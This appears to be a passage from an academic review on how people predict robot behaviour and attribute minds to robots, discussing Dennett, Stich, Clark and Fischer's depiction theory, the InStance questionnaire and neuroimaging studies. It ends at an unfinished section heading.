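An observer could use this method to predict when the cleaner will go back to recharge. In an invented example, if it leaves with 5 percent charge left, it has a 1 in 10 chance of running flat on the way and losing an hour of cleaning, for an average loss of 6 minutes. If it leaves at 10 percent, the chance falls to 1 in 100 but it gives up 2 minutes of cleaning, for an average loss of 2.6 minutes. Leaving at 20 percent almost removes the risk but loses 6 minutes of cleaning. The observer therefore predicts that it will leave at about 10 percent.

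Anderson didn't claim that a system carries out any such calculation. He used "rational" as economists do, to describe behaviour that is optimal, however the system arrives at it. The main difficulty is choosing the goal, since any behaviour is optimal for some goal. If the makers cared more about the battery's lifespan than about clean floors, the cleaner might leave at 30 percent. Some of Anderson's critics also argued that nobody can specify a system's computing limits without considering its internal mechanisms, and an observer who does that is again studying the design.

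There is evidence that people expect efficient behaviour from a very early age. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), the psychologist György Gergely and colleagues showed one group of infants a ball taking a curved path around an obstacle. Another group saw the same curved path, but the obstacle stood behind the ball, where it blocked nothing. Once the infants were used to the scene, the researchers removed the obstacle, and the ball took either the curved path again or a straight one.

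The infants who had seen the ball avoid a real obstacle were more surprised by the curved path than by the straight one, even though they had watched the ball take the curved path repeatedly and had never seen it go straight. If they had learned only how the ball usually moved, the straight path should have surprised them more. The researchers concluded that 12-month-olds can identify an agent's goal and judge whether its action is a rational way to achieve it. Datteri notes that "rational" here means only taking the shortest path that avoids obstacles.

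The infants may not have attributed any mental states to the ball. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (2003) propose that one-year-olds take a "teleological stance", relating an action to a goal and to the constraints of the situation without considering a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, a 1998 paper on the same theory, illustrates the difference with the chicken that crossed the road. Saying that it crossed to get to the other side explains the action without mentioning a mental state, whereas saying that it wanted to be on the other side does mention one.

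This affects predictions when an agent is mistaken. If someone has moved the cleaner's station, an observer who considers only the cleaner's goal and the actual layout of the flat won't expect it to look in the old place.

### Stich's case from ordinary mistakes

Adults also expect other people to make mistakes, and Stich based his main objection to Dennett on this. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011, a reprint of his 1981 essay) gives the example of an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. He may have made an error calculating the setting by hand, or he may have forgotten to allow for the gravity of a nearby asteroid that he knew about and could see through the window. People give explanations like these all the time. But an ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it can't miscalculate or overlook something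 it knows. Stich argues that if we replaced the ordinary notion of belief with Dennett's, we could no longer describe the astronaut's mistake.

Desires raise a similar problem. One of Stich's characters has a severe allergy to chocolate, knows it, and buys the chocolate bar at the checkout anyway. Another dislikes hot weather but spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a spider to add to his collection. A friend who knew either man well might predict his choice, but not by asking what he ought to want.

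Stich also rejects Dennett's claim that, when a prediction fails, people question the agent's rationality last. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy isn't yet very good at mental arithmetic, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat.

He grants that people react to some mistakes as Dennett describes, and compares two factory workers to show which ones. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that causes an explosion. His data logically implied that the operation was dangerous, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. People readily accept that Oscar didn't believe everything his data implied. Otto only has to memorise a few instructions, such as to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. If Otto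 says he knew the instruction and saw the light, but it never occurred to him to order an evacuation, people will suspect a hidden motive.

Stich's explanation is that people compare others with themselves rather than with an ideal of rationality. On his account, when we say that someone believes something, we mean that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead *us* to assert it. People can therefore easily attribute beliefs to someone who is irrational in ways they know from their own experience. They become reluctant to attribute any beliefs to someone who reasons in a way they can't imagine reasoning themselves.

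If that is right, people should find robots hard to predict because robots make different mistakes from people. A robot cleaner may never make an arithmetic mistake, but it might push against the same chair leg forty times. An observer won't expect this if she compares the robot with herself, or if she assumes that it is ideally rational.

### What survives of Dennett's position

One defence of Dennett relies on his view that natural selection gives us a reason to treat creatures as rational. Stich answers that natural selection favours useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. An animal that falls ill once from a food and then avoids all similar foods is reasoning poorly by any textbook standard and will be wrong about many of them, but it will do well if there is plenty else to eat.

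A robot's makers can have the same sort of reason to build in errors. They might program a robot cleaner to treat every dark patch of floor as a drop, so that it never falls down stairs. The cleaner then won't cross a black rug. After seeing this, its owner can say that the cleaner falsely believes there is a drop, but she wouldn't have predicted it by assuming that the cleaner believes whatever truths its experience has made available.

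Defining "rational" as whatever natural selection favours doesn't help. Stich points out that people would then have to study an animal's physiology, history and environment to find out which actions were rational for it. For a robot, they would have to study the design after all.

Dennett also replied more directly that the intentional stance isn't meant to predict lapses. He thought that people predict them using loose generalisations about human weaknesses, but that a rigorous prediction would come from the design or physical stance. In his answer to Stich's essay, he considered what happens when we point out the lemonade seller's mistake. We expect the boy to be surprised, apologise and hand over two cents, because we assume that he thought he had given the right change and that he wants to be fair. Assuming that he is rational therefore helps us predict what happens after the mistake,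 though not the mistake itself.

In a more conciliatory passage, which Stich quotes, Dennett accepted that people correct their predictions using what they have learned from experience, but insisted that they add this knowledge to a basic framework of rationality. Stich prefers this version but objects that we don't know what an ideally rational agent ought to believe. For example, should a frog believe that there is an insect to its right, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth?

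The same question about a robot has practical consequences. The cleaner might believe that its station is in the kitchen, or only that a signal gets stronger to the left. If someone drops a coat over the station and blocks the signal, an observer who attributes the first belief will expect the cleaner to carry on to the kitchen, while one who attributes the second will expect it to wander. To decide which belief to attribute, observers have to find out how the cleaner navigates, because they can't work it out from what the cleaner ought to believe.

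Stich is right that people don't ordinarily predict behavior by assuming ideal rationality. They predict errors of arithmetic, memory and self-control, and easily describe these errors in terms of beliefs and desires. Dennett's method is still useful as a starting point when an observer knows an agent's purpose but little else. In familiar cases, it may not matter much which of them is right, because an observer who starts with an ideal agent and allows for its known faults can reach the same prediction as one who starts with herself and allows for known differences. Neither observer knows which faults or differences to allow for in an unfamiliar robot.

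### Several routes to a prediction

Páez (2020), in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, argues that it is a mistake to apply any single theory of how people understand one another to robots. By "mindreading" he means what psychologists mean, attributing mental states to others to explain and predict what they do. In his view, fifty years of research have shown that people do this in many different ways, depending on their aims, the situation, and the social categories, stereotypes and biases they bring to it. He recommends studying particular kinds of robots, with their own purposes, features and users.

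Páez's arguments against assuming rationality vary in strength. He points out that someone who knows the common biases can predict the wrong answers most people will give to simple questions about probability, which is a good counterexample. His claim that a theory based on rationality can't explain how people interpret a liar is weaker, because lying is often the most rational way for a liar to get what he wants, and an observer can predict lies on that basis. He is more persuasive when he argues that robots aren't necessarily rational just because someone designed them. Many rely on machine-learning systems, which can inherit the biases of the people who train them.

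Csibra and Gergely emphasise goals, but in *‘Obsessed with goals’* they argue that an observer can't infer an action from a goal without further assumptions. One proposal they discuss is that people make the inference by simulation, imagining themselves in the agent's position and seeing what they would do. Stich's account of belief is similar. Someone who simulates needs no theory of rationality, because she predicts what she would do herself, including any mistakes she would make. The method works only as far as the agent resembles her. If she can see a glass door, she will probably expect the robot cleaner to avoid it, although its sensors may not register glass.

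People also predict from traits. Someone who thinks of a colleague as punctual expects him at nine without working out his reasons for coming. Such predictions can go wrong when people treat unrelated qualities as signs of a single trait. *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception* (Swann and Gill, 1997) gives the example of someone who learns that her partner gives to charity and goes to church, and becomes more confident that he has had few sexual partners, because she thinks of all three as "morality". An owner could make the same mistake about a robot cleaner that slows down near furniture, thinking of it as "careful" and expecting it to avoid the cat's tail. The bumper sensor that makes it slow down may not detect the tail.

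People can use stereotypes to predict what a stranger will do, and these are sometimes informative. *The Role of Stereotyping in Overconfident Social Prediction* (1998) examined two campus residences whose inhabitants had distinct reputations, and found that the stereotypes had some predictive value. Swann and Gill measured how much general knowledge of this kind contributes to predictions about someone close. One member of each dating couple predicted how the other would answer four questionnaires. The researchers compared these predictions with the partner's real answers and with those of a randomly chosen person of the same sex as the partner. They measured the match with a correlation, where 1 means that the predictions and answers followed exactly the same pattern.

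| Questionnaire | Match with the partner | Match with a random person |
|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Preferred activities | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Abilities and attractiveness | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Sexual history | 0.51 | 0.24 |

The participants knew something about their particular partners, but they succeeded partly because they knew what people are generally like. Someone meeting a robot for the first time knows much less about what robots are generally like, and some of that knowledge may come from films.

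Predicting from norms and habits requires even less insight into the agent. A driver can predict that oncoming cars will keep to their side of the road without considering what their drivers want. She can predict a robot in the same way if she knows its makers programmed it to follow the norm. To predict from habit, she only needs to have seen the robot before, like the child who knows the cleaner's evening routine.

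### How well people predict one another

If people use these methods on robots, their record with other people is a useful benchmark. *The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990) reports five studies in which participants predicted which of two responses a particular peer would give. The questions covered hypothetical dilemmas, situations set up in the laboratory, and everyday behaviour. Some participants made predictions about their roommates. Others, according to the textbook chapter *Overconfidence* (Open Textbooks, 2016), made predictions about a fellow student they had just met and interviewed. All participants stated how likely each prediction was to be right, and the researchers checked the predictions against the peers' own responses. In the fifth study, participants could bet on either their prediction or a simple chance event, which tested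 whether they believed the probabilities they gave.

Participants were consistently overconfident, about roommates as well as strangers. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* puts this overconfidence at roughly 10 to 15 percent over more than 10,000 judgements, although the figure also covers a second paper and includes people's predictions about themselves. At that level, someone who was 80 percent sure on average would be right 65 to 70 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for tossing a coin to choose between two possible responses.

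Dunning and colleagues found that people were more overconfident when they were very sure, and when they predicted a response that was uncommon among people in general. An invented example shows why the second is a problem. Suppose 80 percent of students would lend their notes to a classmate before an exam. Tom's roommate has noticed that Tom is competitive, and competitive students are twice as common among those who would refuse as among those who would lend. This is real evidence that Tom will refuse, but the probability is still only one in three:

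(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.33

If the roommate relies on his impression of Tom and predicts with 75 percent confidence that Tom will refuse, he will be wrong two times out of three.

Knowing someone better can increase confidence more than accuracy. Swann and Gill analysed 57 dating couples, or 46 for the questions about sexual history. Participants' average confidence in their predictions was between 78 and 82 percent on each of four questionnaires. Confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.53 on the self-esteem questionnaire, but at only 0.17, 0.16 and −0.09 on the other three, none distinguishable from zero. With so few couples, Swann and Gill could easily have missed a weak correlation, and they note that Dunning and colleagues had found a modest one. Participants who were more involved in their relationships were more confident on all four questionnaires, but neither involvement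 nor the length of the relationship predicted accuracy on any.

Professional experience doesn't necessarily help either. In *Intuitive Judgment and the Evaluation of Evidence*, Griffin describes studies that compared experts' predictions about patients and job applicants with those of simple statistical formulas. The experts were very confident, but the formulas were more accurate, and many studies found no relation between the experts' accuracy and their training or experience. In one study, researchers diagnosed psychotic patients by adding up four scores from a personality test, and did better than the best of 29 clinicians. Using such a formula doesn't require any assumptions about rationality, beliefs or desires, but finding one that works requires records of many earlier cases, which someone who meets a new robot doesn't have.

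These studies don't show that people are bad at predicting one another in general, because researchers tend to ask questions on which people differ rather than, for example, whether a roommate will open a door before walking through it. Moore (2008) reports that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks but underestimate it on easy ones. The gap of 10 to 15 percent may therefore be a poor guide to how well calibrated people are when they predict simple everyday acts.

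The best-known failure of social prediction involves the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give another man electric shocks for wrong answers, rising from 15 to 450 volts. The participants weren't told that the shocks were fake. Milgram described the procedure beforehand to 14 psychology students and asked how 100 Americans would behave. On average, the students expected 1.2 of the 100 to continue to 450 volts, and none expected more than 3. In the version that Milgram published in 1963, 26 of the 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

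Milgram ran more than twenty versions of the experiment, and across all of them a little over 40 percent of participants continued to the end, not 65. When he asked participants afterwards, only 56 percent said they had fully believed that the shocks were painful, and those who believed it were more likely to have refused to go on. The students had made their forecast about people who thought they were really hurting someone, so it should be compared with a figure lower than 65 percent, though still many times higher than 1.2. The students may well have been right that most participants wouldn't want to hurt a stranger, but they overestimated how much that desire would affect people's actions once an experimenter was telling them to continue.

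## The view that people treat robots as characters, not as minds

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, propose that someone who says a robot "wants" something is joining in a fiction. They argue that a social robot, one designed to interact with people, depicts an agent much as a puppet or an actor does. In their view, people engage with the character while knowing that the robot is a machine. Dennett and Stich disagree about how people use an agent's beliefs and desires to predict its behavior, but both assume that someone who talks this way about a robot is reasoning about the robot itself.

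Clark, a psychologist, and Fischer, who studies language and technology, wanted to explain why people greet and thank robots even though they know robots run on batteries. When a robot stops moving, people have to decide whether the character it represents has fallen asleep or the battery has died.

### Three scenes

On this account, people see three things in any depiction. Michelangelo's *David* is a block of marble (the base scene). It is also a carving of a man with something slung over his shoulder (the depiction proper), which guides viewers to imagine David about to fight Goliath (the scene depicted). In a robot, the three are the machinery, the figure that moves and speaks, and the character it depicts.

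A robot's character is present in the room, unlike David's fight, which takes place far away and long ago. Clark and Fischer compare this to a 1964 television appearance in which a ventriloquist's dummy, Charlie McCarthy, asked the ventriloquist's daughter, Candice Bergen, to go dancing. She replied "Great idea!", though she knew her father was speaking for the dummy. She engaged with one layer of activity, Charlie's invitation, while appreciating the other, her father's performance.

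Suppose a robot in an office lobby turns to a visitor, raises an arm and says, "Good morning, I'll take you to the lift." Then it freezes with its arm in the air. The visitor's expectation of what happens next depends on whether she is thinking about the host the robot portrays or the machine itself.

| Scene | What has happened | What she expects next |
|---|---|---|
| Base scene (the machine) | The battery or the software has failed | It will stay still until someone recharges or restarts it |
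| Depiction proper (the performance) | The greeting has broken off, or the pause is part of it | The arm will stay up, or it will finish the wave |
| Scene depicted (the receptionist) | The receptionist is thinking, or has dozed off | The receptionist will respond if she speaks |

A visitor can think of a robot receptionist as a machine and as a character at the same time, because she knows how the two are connected. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, understand that it stops behaving like a dog when its power runs out. Similarly, if the receptionist loses power, the visitor can joke that it has fallen asleep while she looks for someone with a charger.

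She may also think about the people who answer for the robot, such as its designers, makers and owners, whom Clark and Fischer call authorities. People usually see a social robot as acting on someone else's behalf, like a shop assistant, and this lets them predict some of what it will do without any theory of its mind. They expect a robot receptionist to know about schedules but not chemistry. If it freezes, they can expect its owners to deal with it.

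It is harder to predict what a robot will do from its character. People guess the character's abilities from what they see and hear, and the more kinds of complicated instruction a robot produces, the more kinds they expect it to understand. But a robot's appearance is always an incomplete guide to what its character can do. Honda's humanoid robot Asimo has no eyes or mouth, yet its character can see and talk. A visitor could easily wave at the lobby robot, expecting it to see them, when its eyes are only painted on.

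### How people behave around robots

Clark and Fischer's main example is a recording of three Danish adults, whom they call Arne, Beth and Carl, meeting a drinks robot named Smooth. When the robot said "Cheers!", Beth raised her glass and said "Cheers" back, although Smooth had no arms and could not drink. A moment later she talked about the robot to the others in Danish, which would have been rude in front of an English-speaking guest. Arne had looked behind the robot to see what it was carrying, and Carl stood back.

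People differ in how socially they respond to robots. When Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi (2010) studied a robot receptionist at the entrance to a university building, about half of its users began by greeting it. The greeters were more polite and made more small talk, while the others treated it more like an information kiosk. The share of people who return a robot's greeting has ranged from 40 percent, for a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory, to 97 percent, for a humanoid called Robovie that chatted with children and teenagers.

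After 15 minutes with Robovie, 60 percent of those 90 children and teenagers told Kahn and colleagues (2012) that the robot had feelings, but 89 percent said a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer think the name caused the confusion, since "Robovie" can refer to the character, who might have feelings, or to the machine, which can be sold. This is plausible, but 38 percent wouldn't say whether Robovie was a living being, and some called it something in between. They may have thought of it as a new kind of thing rather than a machine playing a part.

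### Objections and replies

Dozens of researchers commented on the article in the same journal. In *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) responded on topics including realism, anthropomorphism and the attribution of traits. The original article also contains answers to several of the objections.

The communication researcher Byron Reeves objects that social responses to robots are too fast to be pretence. He and Clifford Nass argued in 1996 that people respond to media automatically, as they would to real life. Förster, Broz and Neerincx describe a case in their commentary that supports him. A man was teaching words to a childlike robot called Deechee. He chose to use mostly single words because he thought this would suit its learning algorithm. But when Deechee began saying "done" at the wrong moments, he lapsed from treating it as a machine into telling it off: "no! don't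 say done!"

Clark and Fischer give two replies. First, if social responses were fully automatic, people wouldn't differ so much in whether they return a greeting. Second, imagining can be fast. An audience watching *Hamlet* has to imagine the prince turning to Ophelia at the moment the actor turns, and this process is largely automatic. The second reply answers the point about speed, but if "pretence" includes responses that people neither choose nor notice, it is hard to say how pretence differs from simply responding to the robot as an agent.

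Eng and colleagues argue that people treat robots as real agents once they are face to face with them. They cite an experiment by Bartneck and Hue (2008), who told participants to switch off a robotic cat and said that this would erase its memories and personality. The cat pleaded, and participants answered with remarks like "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!" Such replies don't settle the question, since Candice Bergen also answered a dummy. Actions that involve risk or sacrifice are better evidence. The philosophers Blatter and Weber-Guskar point out that soldiers have risked their lives to save the robots they worked with, whereas people frightened by a film don't run out of the cinema. They suggest that people can separate the character from the machine in thought but not always in feeling.

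Friedman and Tasimi raise a more basic problem. People hold back with depictions, as when children pretending to eat plastic fruit don't bite into it. They also hold back with robots, but this could be because they see the robot as a real agent with limited abilities and few rights. People buy and sell dogs, and hold the owners liable for any damage, without thinking that a dog depicts anything. So either view can explain why the visitor in the lobby would call a technician and not an ambulance.

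The commentary by Caruana and Cross comes closest to defending the idea that people take robots for agents with intentions of their own, and argues that people often do so even when the robot has none. A puppet has visible strings and a ventriloquist sits beside his dummy, but the person who controls a robot may be out of sight or may have finished work on it years earlier. Some people also know little about what robots can do, or have learned about them from films. If the visitor believes the robot decides for itself, she isn't pretending when she asks what it will decide.

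Dennett's position doesn't require Beth to believe that, and it lets her change stance whenever it suits her. Her behaviour fits his account as well, since she could have taken the intentional stance when she returned the toast and the design stance when she turned to her friends. Switching back and forth is therefore weak evidence for the character view, although Dennett's account doesn't explain why anyone would drink a toast with a machine.

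### What people may believe about a robot's mind

The character view also concerns what people think is real. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether the things that theories mention really exist, and their positions can be applied to ordinary remarks such as "the cleaner believes its station is in the kitchen".

| Position | What the speaker thinks |
|---|---|
| Realism | The cleaner really has this belief |
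| Eliminativism | It has no such belief |
| Reductionism | It has no such belief, but something else about it, such as a stored map, makes the remark reasonable |
| Fictionalism | It has the belief in a story, as Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street in Conan Doyle's stories |
| Agnosticism | The speaker has no view either way |

Clark and Fischer's theory is fictionalist. The positions can overlap, since someone who thinks the cleaner has a belief only in a story may also think that it has none in fact. She may also take it as a working assumption that the cleaner has the belief, which is compatible with any of the five positions. No one can tell her position from her words alone, because people with different positions might make the same remark.

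A reductionist and a realist might also make the same forecast. Suppose again that the cleaner hasn't detected that its station was moved from the kitchen to the hall. An engineer, a reductionist, reasons that the stored map still shows the station in the kitchen. Her son, a realist, reasons that the cleaner still thinks the station is there. Both are 90 percent sure that it will drive to the kitchen. If it does, both were right, and neither has learned anything about whether it has a mind. If they made the same forecasts as each other every evening for a hundred evenings, they would be equally accurate and equally well calibrated.

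Her daughter is playing a game in which the cleaner is a hungry pet and the station is its food bowl. She too will say "kitchen" if the pet doesn't know that someone has moved the bowl. If the pet can smell its food, she will say "hall" and be wrong, because she has misjudged what the cleaner can sense. A realist who thought it could detect the station from a distance would make the same mistake.

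Forecasts about a fictional character can also be sincere. Gerrig's commentary describes a study in which people spoke aloud while watching film clips. In one clip, from Hitchcock's *Marnie*, a thief with her shoes in her coat pockets creeps past a cleaner. One viewer repeatedly warned her that a shoe was going to fall out, then said, "there it goes". The viewer was talking to a fictional character, but based the prediction on how shoes behave in shallow pockets.

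Thellman and Ziemke wrote that they knew of no evidence that whether people think a robot's mental states are real affects how well they predict its behavior. One philosophical objection is that anyone who sincerely attributes a belief to a robot already thinks the belief is real. People can say something without meaning it literally, but it is hard to see how they could *believe* something non-literally. Even if this is right, people can predict what a robot will do by merely assuming that it has a belief. Their view could still affect their predictions indirectly, since someone who thinks the robot's mental states are real might also suppose that a cleaning robot can get bored, and expect it to skip a room.

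### When the robot breaks down

If the character view and the rational-agent view can both explain greetings, toasts and changes of perspective, a test between them needs a case where they lead to different expectations. Breakdowns are promising because people then expect different things of the character, the agent and the machine. Healey and colleagues, citing Dennett, note that when an interaction with a robot fails, people start to ask who made it, what it is supposed to do and whether the hardware has failed. People ask similar questions about one another, such as whether someone is too junior to answer, is lying or can't hear. Healey and colleagues suggest measuring a robot's social competence by how often people blame the hardware.

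Simply recording whether the visitor in the lobby gives up on the frozen robot wouldn't settle much. Suppose she treats it as a rational agent and assumes that 95 percent of its stops are deliberate, perhaps to let someone pass, and 5 percent are faults. If only 2 percent of deliberate stops last longer than 30 seconds, while every fault does, then after 30 seconds the probability of a fault is:

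0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.72

She should now go and find someone, just as she would if she got tired of playing along with a character.

An experimenter could learn more by telling visitors beforehand that the robot has no microphone. Visitors who predict from what the robot can sense should then expect speaking to it to have no effect, while those who predict from its character might expect a reply, since receptionists can hear. Many people would probably say "Hello?" anyway, so the experimenter should ask them to bet on whether the robot will answer. A visitor who says "Hello?" but bets against a reply is talking to the robot as a character while basing the prediction on what the machine can sense.

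The visitors' expectations could differ again once a technician has restarted the robot. If they see it as a rational agent that remembers the visitor and still wants to take her to the lift, they should expect it to set off at once. If they see it as a receptionist who had dozed off, they would expect it to apologise first. If they see it as a machine that runs its program from the beginning, they will expect it to raise its arm and say good morning again.

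Clark and Fischer's theory is compatible with all three expectations, because in it people can adopt any of these perspectives and switch quickly between them. Clark and Fischer don't specify which one people use when they have to predict what a robot will do. Bartneck complained in his commentary that the theory has too many loosely connected parts to test as a whole, and that no experiment had yet shown it to do better than its rivals. To make it testable on prediction, its defenders would have to say in advance when people predict from the character, for example when a wrong guess has no consequences for them, and when they predict from the machine.

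## Whether people do attribute intentions to robots

People may talk to a robot that has stopped moving as if it had a mind, even if they doubt it can hear them, so researchers need more than overheard remarks to find out whether people attribute intentions to robots. They have asked participants to rate a robot's actions, to choose between two explanations of those actions, and to play games against robots while having their brains scanned. Participants often described robots in terms of goals and beliefs, but how often depended heavily on the method and on what the robot was doing.

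### Ratings of what a robot did

In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) showed 90 Swedish-speaking university students eight pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. The captions included "Ellis mops the floor", "Ellis burns the cake" and "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner". Ellis was a woman in the pictures shown to 47 of the students and a humanoid robot in those shown to the other 43. The students rated from 1 to 7 how intentional each behaviour was, in the sense of being done on purpose.

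The average was 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot. The students also rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were for each behaviour, such as a conscious goal or an uncontrollable event, and in about four-fifths of the comparisons they found the cause equally plausible for both. But they thought the robot had somewhat less control over its behaviour (4.08, against 4.61 for the woman).

The nearly identical averages hide a small difference. Desirable behaviours scored 5.40 for the woman and 5.00 for the robot. Since the other half of the behaviours were undesirable, those must have averaged about 2.9 for the woman and 3.3 for the robot. The overall gap for undesirable behaviours could be due to chance, but three of the four differed significantly when taken singly. (One sentence in the paper's results gives the direction the other way round, but the averages and the discussion agree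 that the robot scored higher.)

The students' strong agreement with one another doesn't show that they were confident, though Thellman and colleagues took it as a sign that they were. If every student thought there was a 60 percent chance that the robot burned the cake by accident, they would agree completely but all be unsure.

The captions are a more serious problem. A student who has just read that the robot "lies" can hardly deny that it acted on purpose, because lying is deliberate. Schellen and Wykowska (2019) add in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* that ratings of pictures and written scenarios show how people think about a behaviour in the abstract, not how they react when a robot does it in front of them.

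The choice of behaviours also affects what a study finds. *Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots* (Zerka, 2023) describes an earlier study in which Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle collected 78 behaviours from research on robots. They asked 239 people how intentional, surprising or desirable each would be for a human or for a robot, and picked out 29 that people judged alike for both. Researchers who use only those 29 can compare humans and robots fairly, but they leave out many of the cases in which people judge the two differently.

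Another approach is to study how people explain what a robot did. In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, de Graaf and Malle (2019) argue that the wording of an explanation can reveal an attribution that the speaker never states. If someone says that a robot cleaner turned "because it thought the station was in the kitchen", the mental verb makes the attribution explicit. The explanation "because the station is in the kitchen" has no such verb, but it makes sense only if the cleaner has somehow registered where the station is. Research of this kind suggests that people use the same sorts of explanation for robots as for one another, though not necessarily with the same meaning.

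### Choosing between two descriptions

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) introduced a questionnaire, now known as the InStance test, in which people weigh mental explanations against mechanical ones. Its 34 stories, each told in three photographs, are about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. In one story, iCub receives three coins and looks at them. Participants then move a slider between "Because iCub thinks it deserves more" and "Because iCub is counting". The slider starts at 50, on a scale from 0 (fully mechanistic) to 100 (fully mentalistic).

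The 106 Italian speakers who took the test averaged 40.73, slightly on the mechanistic side. Averages for the 34 stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, and only nine were above 50. Marchesi and colleagues showed that the overall average was well above 0 and concluded that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance toward a robot. Being above 0 is a low standard, because the average could be 0 only if every participant had moved every slider all the way to the mechanistic end.

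Among the 89 participants who had no experience with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above it, and their answers to single stories tended to lie towards one end of the slider. Most of them gave mechanical explanations for some stories and mental explanations for others, so an average near 40 doesn't mean that people typically see a robot as 40 percent minded.

Scores were much higher for stories that showed iCub with a person. The published averages for each story give a mean of about 50 for the 13 stories with a person and about 35 for the other 21. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) found the same pattern when they revised the test in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*. They gave the original stories to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 whose scores were most consistent with one another. The six stories with a person averaged 50.78, and the six with iCub alone averaged 30.62. With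 135 new participants, the averages were 49.19 and 28.35.

Spatola and colleagues suggest that interactions are harder to make sense of than solitary acts, so people fall back on a familiar way of explaining them. A simpler possibility is that the scenarios in which the robot has company come with different descriptions, some of which may just make better stories. In one item the choice is between "iCub was unbalanced for a moment" and "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at opponent's cards". Many people would find the second more interesting whatever they think of robots, and as Spatola and colleagues point out, it also contains a moral judgement.

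### What the InStance test measures

The two kinds of description overlap somewhat. Before the 2019 study, 14 volunteers with philosophy degrees rated the sentences without the pictures, from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale, so Marchesi and colleagues rewrote 15 pairs. Even then, the mechanistic sentence "iCub is counting" describes something that people do with their minds.

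There is also no human score to compare with iCub's 40.73, so nobody can say whether it is high or low. The researchers tried to make a version with a human actor, but participants found it strange to read that a person was calibrating his motors and thought the actor seemed robotic.

The slider also forces people to trade one explanation off against the other. Someone who thinks that iCub looked at the cards because it wanted to win, and that it wanted to win because its makers programmed it to, can only put the slider in the middle. Someone who finds neither explanation convincing will leave it there too. Spatola and colleagues accept that the opposition between the two explanations is only an assumption.

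The test's most important limitation, which Datteri pointed out in questionnaires of this kind, is that it measures whether people attribute mental states to a robot, not whether they consider it rational. Marchesi and colleagues quote Dennett's definition of the intentional stance in full, but no item in their test depends on rationality. A participant who chooses "trying to cheat" would get the same score whether they think iCub is cheating cleverly or so clumsily that everyone at the table can see it.

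Participants also don't predict anything, since they see how the story ends and only have to choose an explanation for it. Researchers could test prediction by hiding the third photograph, asking people to choose among several possible endings and recording how sure they are. The kitchen study has the same limitation, because a student who rates mopping the floor at 6 out of 7 for intentionality hasn't said whether she expects the robot to mop the corridor next.

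The two studies measure different attributions. Thellman and colleagues asked whether acts were done on purpose, while Marchesi and colleagues were interested in states such as beliefs and desires, which have intentionality in the philosophical sense. Their results therefore don't conflict, although the first study suggests that people see a robot much as they see a human, and the second that they lean towards mechanical explanations.

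### Brain activity during games

Some researchers have measured brain activity instead of using questionnaires. When people think about what others believe or want, a set of brain regions called the mentalising network becomes more active. It includes the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the right temporoparietal junction, above and behind the right ear.

Thierry Chaminade and colleagues, in *How do we think machines think?* (2012), scanned people's brains while they played rock-paper-scissors. Participants believed they were playing against a human, a humanoid robot with artificial intelligence, or a computer that chose at random. The medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction responded only to the human. Some regions involved in attention and controlling movement responded more to the robot than to the random computer, but less than to the human. The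 researchers concluded that people don't take the intentional stance toward an artificial opponent the way they do toward a person.

An earlier experiment suggested instead that robots fall somewhere between computers and people. In *Can Machines Think?* (2008), Krach, Hegel and colleagues had people play a game of cooperation and betrayal against a computer, a simple robot, a more human-looking robot and a human. Activity in the mentalising network increased with each more human-like opponent.

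Later studies suggest that an opponent's appearance is only part of the explanation. *Re-imaging the intentional stance* separated what the opponent was from how it played. Participants believed they faced a professional human player, a human following a script, a computer program that analysed their strategy, or a computer following a script. The mentalising network responded when they thought the opponent was actively choosing its moves, even if it was a computer. In *Beyond human-likeness*, people watched videos of their opponents reacting to wins and losses. The humanoid robot had only two lights for eyes, whereas a mechanical-looking robot with a forklift had expressive eyes drawn in pixels. The researchers concluded that how social a robot seemed mattered more than how human it looked.

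Schellen and Wykowska describe another experiment, in which participants interacted with the same robotic figure throughout and only their beliefs about what controlled it varied. Brain regions involved in mentalising were more active when participants thought that a person was controlling the figure than when they thought that its actions were preprogrammed. However, participants may have been thinking about the person rather than the figure when they believed a person was in control.

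This evidence doesn't support a firm yes or no. Rock-paper-scissors is a narrow test. *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal in theory of mind* scanned 48 people playing it against an opponent they believed was human, and redesigned the task because earlier versions had restricted players' choices or used too few trials. A brain region can also become active for reasons other than attributing beliefs. Chaminade's result is best read as showing that people don't automatically treat a robot as a mind whenever they compete with it, not that they never do.

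### What raises or lowers attribution

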